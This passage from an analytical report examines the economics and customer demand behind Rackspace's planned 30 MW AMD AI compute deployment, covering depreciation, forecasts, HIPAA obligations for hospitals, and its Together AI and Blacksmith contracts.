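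Rents often fall as newer chips arrive. In June 2025, Amazon cut the rental price of its Nvidia H100 servers by 44%, about two years after introducing them. A cut of that size would reduce revenue in the example from $20 million to $11.2 million, leaving $1.2 million of EBITDA per MW.

A slow decline in revenue can be nearly as damaging. In the next table, revenue starts at the same $20 million and falls by a constant percentage each year, while fixed costs stay at $10 million.

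| Yearly fall in revenue | EBITDA per MW over five years | Whether it covers the $37.5 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50.0 million | Yes, after 3.75 years |
| 5% | $40.5 million | Yes, after about 4.5 years |
| 10% | $31.9 million | No, it covers 85% |
| 15% | $24.2 million | No, it covers 65% |

If revenue fell 10% a year, Rackspace would not earn back the cost of the equipment even by running it past the fifth year, because revenue would drop below running costs in the eighth year.

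Long contracts reduce this danger because a customer who has agreed to a price for five years can't demand the market rate in the third. They also prevent Rackspace from raising its price if demand rises. Rents do not always fall, since buyers who can't get new chips may pay well for old ones. Still, the tables show why the first two or three years matter so much. If Rackspace spent six months waiting for customers, it would lose some of the time when it can charge the most for the chips.

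### What EBITDA leaves out

EBITDA excludes depreciation, so a 60% EBITDA margin leaves out the largest cost of renting out GPUs, which is buying them. Depreciation spreads that cost over the years a company expects to use the equipment. If Rackspace expects $37.5 million of machines to last five years, it records depreciation of $7.5 million a year. Subtracting that from EBITDA of $10 million leaves $2.5 million before interest.

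The result depends heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. Over six years, depreciation would be $6.25 million a year, leaving $3.75 million, exactly enough to pay the first year's interest at 10%. Over four years, only about $0.6 million would remain. If the machines became worthless after three years, Rackspace would lose $2.5 million a year before paying any interest.

A GPU can keep working long after it stops being profitable. If a competitor with newer chips, such as Nvidia's Vera Rubin, can answer twice as many requests with the same electricity, it can lower its prices until Rackspace's older machines barely cover their running costs. Rackspace can buy better chips for later phases, but it would still owe money on the ones already installed.

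Rackspace's adjusted EBITDA was $66 million in the second quarter, but that excludes $70 million of depreciation and amortisation, so its profit was far lower. About $31 million of that expense came from spreading out the cost of past acquisitions, which Rackspace won't have to repeat. The remaining $39 million relates mostly to equipment and software that it will eventually have to replace. GPUs would increase that part of the expense considerably.

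### Using existing space and giving up low-margin work

Rackspace has responded to doubts about the cost by saying it can put the machines in data centres it already has. Huang's estimate leaves $15 million to $25 million per MW for everything other than Nvidia's equipment, including the building and its electrical supply. Avoiding much of that expense gives Rackspace an advantage over a company that has to build from nothing. Rackspace also pays for its existing space whether or not customers fill it, so a new use can help cover the rent.

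The space is cheap only if Rackspace had no other good use for it. The private-cloud income Rackspace gives up by reserving rooms for AI is a cost of the AI project, even though it will not appear among the expenses of running GPUs.

Rackspace also says it is giving up low-margin work to concentrate on AI. Its 2026 forecasts show the effect so far. Amounts are in millions of dollars, except the loss per share.

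| | May | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,600–2,700 | 2,450–2,550 | 2,510–2,560 |
| Private-cloud revenue | 1,025–1,075 | 1,000–1,050 | 995–1,015 |
| Public-cloud revenue | 1,575–1,625 | 1,450–1,500 | 1,515–1,545 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 305–315 | 285–295 | 285–295 |
| Non-GAAP loss per share | $0.15–$0.20 | $0.25–$0.30 | $0.25–$0.30 |

In July, Rackspace cut its revenue forecast by $150 million and its EBITDA forecast by $20 million. The EBITDA cut was about 13% of the revenue cut, slightly more than the 12% margin Rackspace had expected for the whole company. If Rackspace had dropped only its least profitable work, EBITDA should have fallen by less. According to Quartr, supply constraints also contributed to the July revenue cut, so it was not entirely Rackspace's choice.

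In its November forecast, Rackspace restored $35 million of the $150 million, measured from the midpoint of each range. Sanders reported that third-quarter revenue was $609 million, above the $574 million analysts had expected. However, all of the increase in the full-year forecast came from public cloud, the business Rackspace is trying to rely on less. Rackspace lowered its private-cloud forecast again, partly because a large healthcare project had moved into 2027, and left its EBITDA forecast unchanged.

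Rackspace has also found it difficult to predict its results over much shorter periods. On 9 July, after the second quarter had ended, it estimated that quarter's revenue at $641 million to $649 million, but the final figure was $670 million. The error was in shareholders' favour, but it is a reason to treat forecasts for machines that Rackspace has yet to buy as rough. In August, analysts expected a 2026 loss of 18 cents per share, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rackspace beats expectations but its losses pile up amid aggressive AI pivot* (2026). Rackspace kept its own forecast at a loss of 25 to 30 cents. Its interest costs were still rising in the third quarter, before the AI machines had begun to bring in much money.

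## Who will use the capacity and how far deployment has come

The chips lose value quickly, so Rackspace needs paying customers soon after it switches the machines on. In November 2026 it announced contracts with two technology companies, rather than with hospitals, banks or public bodies. It expects the contracts to bring in $610 million in total, but neither is for AMD GPUs.

### What the law requires of a hospital

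The main American law on patient data is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). It applies to hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. Its Privacy Rule limits what they may do with the data. A hospital can use a patient's records to treat her or send a bill without asking permission, but it can't sell them to an advertiser. The Security Rule requires the hospital to assess the risks to its electronic records and protect against them.

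The HIPAA Security Rule leaves most technical choices to the hospital. It does not specify a type of server, and the government does not certify products as compliant, so a supplier's claim of compliance is its own opinion.

Before a hospital gives Rackspace any patient data, the two must sign a business associate agreement. In it, Rackspace would promise to use the data only for agreed purposes, protect it, report breaches, and return or destroy it when the agreement ends, if feasible. Subcontractors that handle the data, which could include Palantir and Uniphore, must accept similar duties. Regulators can also fine Rackspace directly. Under federal guidance, a cloud company that stores patient data needs such an agreement even if the data is encrypted and the company has no key. A hospital that stored records on a bare-metal server would therefore probably need one.

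Each user needs a separate login, and the system has to record what each user does. Without those records, a hospital could not tell whether a nurse had looked up a neighbour's test results.

HIPAA does not require hospitals to keep data in the United States, though they should consider the added risk of storing it abroad. Some state health programmes forbid foreign storage in their contracts, and many hospitals insist on American data centres. Rackspace would therefore often have to promise a location because of a customer's contract rather than HIPAA.

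### One request from a doctor

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department asks an AI system whether her patient has ever reacted badly to penicillin. A system of the kind Rackspace proposes would typically handle the question like this:

1. The hospital's login system confirms who the doctor is, and its records software confirms that she may see this patient's file.
2. The hospital encrypts the question and sends it to a gateway in the data centre. The gateway checks her permission and logs her name, the patient and the time.
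3. A search program looks for relevant passages in that patient's notes. If it searched the wrong file, the doctor could get an answer about somebody else's allergies.
4. A GPU runs a language model on the question and the passages. In an ordinary system, the text is readable in the GPU's memory while the model works on it.
5. The model answers that the patient had a rash after taking amoxicillin, a related drug, and gives a link to the original note. The gateway logs the answer, the version of the model and the passages it used.
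6. The doctor reads the note and decides what to prescribe.

The log, the search index and any backups now contain patient data, so the hospital and its supplier have to protect those copies too. They also have to decide how long to keep them. Deleting the log early reduces the harm from a break-in, but makes it harder to investigate a wrong answer six months later.

Rackspace would do more of this work for some services than for others. For the Enterprise Inference Engine, Rackspace promises "full auditability", according to News in the Channel, and would run most of steps two to five. A hospital that rented bare metal would have to build the gateway, search program and logs itself.

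### What dedicated hardware does for a hospital

Rackspace proposes its bare-metal service for customers who need physical isolation. A dedicated server helps a hospital most in the fourth step of the example, when the patient's data is readable in memory. The table compares a dedicated server with what a hospital can get from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

| What the hospital needs | Does a dedicated server provide it? | What the large public clouds offer |
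|---|---|---|
| No other customers on the machine | Yes | Dedicated servers for some services, usually at extra cost |
| A business associate agreement | No, the supplier has to sign one | A standard agreement that covers listed services |
| Control over who sees which record | No | Login and permission tools that the hospital sets up |
| Audit records | No | Logging tools that the hospital configures and checks |
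| A known location for data | Partly, because backups and logs may be elsewhere | A choice of region for most services |
| Steady response times | Partly, because the hospital's own users can still overload it | Reserved capacity, usually at extra cost |

HIPAA does not require dedicated hardware. Amazon once made customers process patient data on machines they did not share with others, but dropped that condition in 2017. AMD's own EPYC CPUs weaken the case for separate machines because they can encrypt each customer's memory with a different key. Google and Microsoft use that feature to protect customers on shared servers, though data on a GPU needs separate protection.

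A dedicated server also does not protect against stolen passwords. In 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter the systems of Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, through a remote-access page that did not require a second proof of identity. The breach exposed data on about 190 million people. The attack could have worked whether or not the company shared its servers with anyone.

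In December 2022, ransomware attackers broke into Rackspace's hosted email service, which had nearly 30,000 customers. Rackspace said the attackers had reached the mailboxes of 27 customers, and it closed the service instead of rebuilding it. Email hosting was a small and separate part of the business, so the attack is weak evidence about how Rackspace would run a hospital's AI. Still, a hospital considering a single operator should ask what the company changed afterwards.

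The large cloud providers also have ties to hospital software. In 2023, Microsoft and Epic agreed to build OpenAI's models, running on Microsoft's cloud, into Epic's records software. A hospital can therefore keep its Epic records with Rackspace while some of its AI runs on Microsoft's cloud. Oracle competes with Rackspace even more closely, because it owns Cerner, Epic's main rival in hospital records, and rents out bare-metal servers with AMD Instinct GPUs.

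Rackspace's best customers are probably hospitals that already keep their records in its data centres and want to run models they choose themselves. They could keep the data where it is and deal with a supplier they know. A hospital that is satisfied with the AI features in its records software has much less reason to rent GPUs.

### The evidence that hospitals want AMD GPUs

In the June release, AMD and Rackspace said that healthcare providers had expressed early interest in "accelerated compute for clinical AI and inference at scale". They did not name the providers or say how many there were. That interest is in fast AI computing generally, which Nvidia's chips could also provide. Hospitals commonly talk to several suppliers before they buy, so their interest is very weak evidence of future sales.

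The AdventHealth contract is much firmer, but it is not an order for AMD GPUs. Rackspace is moving the hospital group's systems into its private cloud, and a records system like Epic runs on CPUs. The contract shows that a large hospital group trusts Rackspace with essential systems, and it makes AdventHealth an obvious prospect for AI services.

Rackspace is clearly trying to sell AI to such customers. In late September, it published an article on making healthcare migrations more predictable, and in October it published another, "Design a Connected Healthcare Cloud for Epic, Data and AI".

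Migrations can also run late. Kearing reported that Rackspace had moved a large healthcare implementation from 2026 into the first half of 2027. If hospitals add AI only after moving their records, such delays would leave new GPUs idle for longer.

The Palantir partnership has produced more signed business. Rackspace signed seven contracts in the roughly three months between its August and November earnings calls. By November, five were being deployed and customers were using the other two in production. This is good progress, but the contracts are not evidence of demand for AMD's chips. In September, Rackspace (2026) announced the Institutional Sovereign Pod, a product for regulated customers that will combine Palantir's Foundry and AIP software with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A hospital or bank that comes to Rackspace for Palantir's software may well end up using Nvidia hardware.

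HGS, an Indian outsourcing company that runs call centres and back-office work for other businesses, is the closest thing to a signed customer for the AMD plan. On 29 October, Rackspace (2026) announced a multi-year agreement to supply HGS with private AI infrastructure "powered by AMD". It called HGS the first announced customer of its Managed Compute and Inference Platform that is a global systems integrator ("GSI"), a company that builds and runs computer systems for large organisations.

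The HGS deal suggests some demand for AI services on AMD equipment at Rackspace. The word "inference" makes GPUs likely, but "powered by AMD" could also describe a system with EPYC CPUs. HGS may handle sensitive data for its clients, which could include banks. It is not an obvious way for Rackspace to reach hospitals, because it sold its healthcare-services business in 2022.

### How many hospitals it would take to fill 30 MW

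Even hospitals that adopt AI eagerly might need little of this capacity. At 1% of its speed in the April MLPerf test, one AMD server would produce about 170,000 short summaries a day.

A hospital group with 10,000 doctors and nurses who each make 100 such requests a day, or a million in total, would need six servers. With eight GPUs per server and 2 kW per GPU, the servers would draw about 0.1 MW. Tripling the capacity to handle the busiest hours would raise that to 0.3 MW. Rackspace would need 100 such hospital groups to fill 30 MW.

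AI agents could change this result. An agent that reads a patient's whole history, checks it against treatment guidelines and drafts a letter to the insurer might use 100 times as much computing as a short summary. If all the group's requests were like this, the group could use all 30 MW by itself. Real demand is probably somewhere between these extremes, but ordinary paperwork alone is unlikely to use the full capacity. This may help explain why Rackspace's largest announced AI contracts are with technology companies, which can each use several megawatts.

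### The HFS survey

Rackspace (2026) published broader evidence of demand on 12 November, from a survey it conducted with HFS Research. HFS surveyed 502 senior AI decision-makers in August and September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* (2026), they worked in eight industries and four regions, at companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. Every company was at least testing AI, and 83% already had it in production.

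These are some of the main answers:

| Subject | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI had made the workforce more productive | 58% |
| AI had lowered costs | 42% |
| AI had measurably increased revenue | 21% |
| Governance failures were a bigger barrier than technical ones | 78% |
| Oversight of autonomous AI after deployment fell short | 55% |
| The organisation had no single, consistent way to run AI in production | 44% |
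| Preferred one accountable partner for models, platforms and infrastructure | 61% |
| Would pay extra, beyond the price of the raw infrastructure, if a provider managed everything and answered for governance | 73% |

The last two answers support Rackspace's plan most directly. But respondents who say they would pay more aren't committing to do so, and raw infrastructure sets a low bar, since almost any managed service costs more than bare servers. It would have been more useful to ask whether they would pay Rackspace more than they now pay Microsoft or Amazon for a managed service. The 61% who want one accountable partner could also choose one of the big clouds.

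HFS recommends that companies appoint an operator to oversee the performance, cost and governance of their AI. HFS says the operator could be an internal team, a managed-services company, or several suppliers under shared management, so a company could follow the advice without hiring Rackspace.

The survey is also a poor guide to hospitals. If HFS divided its sample evenly, each industry had about 63 respondents. For a random sample of that size, a result near 50% could be wrong by about 12 percentage points in either direction, and business surveys rarely use random samples.

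### Together AI and Blacksmith

The two contracts that Rackspace announced in November are better evidence than a survey because customers have agreed to pay.

| | Together AI | Blacksmith |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's business | Runs AI models for developers and companies | Builds and tests other companies' code |
| Equipment | Nvidia GB300 systems | AMD EPYC CPUs and storage |
| Expected value | $380 million | $230 million |
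| Expected timing | In service by mid-2027 | Deployment starts in early 2027 |

The Together AI contract is subject to conditions. Together AI and Rackspace also signed a letter of intent about adding more capacity and jointly selling an AI service to enterprises. Kandiah called the expansion a potential multibillion-dollar opportunity but stressed that the letter was not a definitive agreement. Together AI may already have regulated customers, and the proposed joint service could bring in more. These customers would use Nvidia's chips, at least under the contract signed so far.

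Blacksmith runs continuous integration. Each time a programmer changes a piece of software, Blacksmith's servers assemble the new version and run hundreds or thousands of small tests on it. If a test fails, the programmer can fix the mistake before customers see it. This work suits CPUs because it is varied and done step by step.

AI has increased the demand for such testing. Rackspace said in its *Press Releases* summary of the deal that AI agents are writing code at unprecedented speeds, and that all of this code needs testing. The contract therefore supports AMD's argument that AI creates work for CPUs as well as GPUs. But Blacksmith will not use the servers to run a hospital's AI models, and may not run any AI models on them.

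In June, Tech Edition's *AMD and Rackspace sign agreement for planned 30 MW AI compute rollout* said the plan centred on managed AI infrastructure. Blacksmith's multi-year agreement is instead for dedicated computing, according to Baystreet.ca's *Rackspace Teams up with Blacksmith*, and Kearing described it as bare metal, which leaves most of the work to the customer. Together AI also has its own software for running models and its own customers. Neither contract is evidence for or against Kandiah's claim that regulated organisations will pay extra for one company to run the whole system.

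### Whether Blacksmith counts towards the 30 MW

Rackspace promised to dedicate 30 MW to AMD's products, and the companies listed EPYC CPUs among them, so Blacksmith's servers could count toward the 30 MW. But the contract is titled "GPU-as-a-Service Agreement", and AMD's main rights and duties under it concern GPU capacity.

The timing of Rackspace's forecasts suggests that its target for AMD equipment includes a 2 MW site in northern Virginia, which it plans to equip from early 2027. In July, Rackspace aimed to have 15 MW running by the end of 2027. In November, it raised the target for AMD equipment to about 17 MW, an increase that matches the site's capacity. A Chinese news brief, TMTPost's *Rackspace预计到2027年底，基于AMD和英伟达的AI算力规模将达到20–22兆瓦*, reported that the site will provide 2 MW of computing and storage but did not name the customer.

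That customer is almost certainly Blacksmith. Blacksmith's contract also combines computing with storage and starts in early 2027, and the brief appeared on the day Rackspace announced the deal. The revenue is also consistent, since $230 million from 2 MW over five years would be $23 million per MW a year, close to Rackspace's forecast for its AI capacity. Together AI is a poor match because its Nvidia systems are due to enter service by mid-2027 and will probably need more than 2 MW.

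If Blacksmith accounts for the increase from 15 to 17 MW, Rackspace's plan for other AMD equipment, including the GPUs, did not grow between July and November. But the match could be a coincidence, because both targets are round numbers and Rackspace may have changed how it counts.

Counting Blacksmith toward the 30 MW would also make the total a less impressive gain for AMD, because Rackspace would probably have bought EPYC servers for Blacksmith without the June agreement. Rackspace already bought mostly AMD CPUs, and AMD says Rackspace chose them after testing each of its products on both Intel and EPYC processors. A GPU order would be better evidence that the partnership had created new business.

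### How the targets fit together

Rackspace has published several overlapping totals, and adding them up would count some machines twice.

| When Rackspace gave the target | Target | Equipment covered |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 30 MW, from late 2026 through 2028 | AMD |
| July 2026 | Nearly 2 MW by the end of 2026 | The first AMD machines |
| July 2026 | 15 MW by the end of 2027 | Presumably all AMD |
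| November 2026 | About 17 MW by the end of 2027 | AMD |
| November 2026 | 20 to 22 MW by the end of 2027 | AMD and Together AI's Nvidia systems |

The 20 to 22 MW total consists of the 17 MW of AMD equipment and 3 to 5 MW for Together AI. If the 17 MW includes Blacksmith's site, about 15 MW remains for all other AMD customers. HGS is the only one of these that Rackspace has clearly announced. Together AI and Blacksmith would then account for 5 to 7 MW, between a quarter and a third of the total.

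The nearly 2 MW planned for the end of 2026 is probably separate from the 2 MW in northern Virginia. Rackspace set the 2026 target four months before it announced the Blacksmith contract, and work on the Virginia site does not begin until 2027.

### What was in place by December 2026

By early December, Rackspace and AMD had not publicly confirmed that AMD had accepted any deployment under the June contract. HGS and Blacksmith have agreements with Rackspace as its customers, so those agreements do not show that AMD has promised to buy any unsold capacity.

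Financing was also unconfirmed. By June, Rackspace had identified sources of funding for the first deployment, but in November Kandiah still listed financing among the possible causes of delay. Rackspace's operations generated $36 million in cash in the third quarter, about half of what it expected the first deployment to cost, and the company also had to pay for other equipment and leases. It may have sold shares to cover some of the rest.

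Neither company had announced that customers were using AMD GPUs at Rackspace under the agreement. The companies do not have to announce every installation, and HGS or an unnamed customer may already be using some of them. Rackspace also had until the end of the month to reach its target of nearly 2 MW. At 2 kW per GPU, that would be fewer than 1,000 GPUs, a small enough installation to finish without much publicity.

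Even if Rackspace reached that target on time, it would have to add about 15 MW of AMD equipment in 2027, or more than 1 MW a month, to meet the next one. It would be installing Together AI's systems and finishing the delayed healthcare project that same year.
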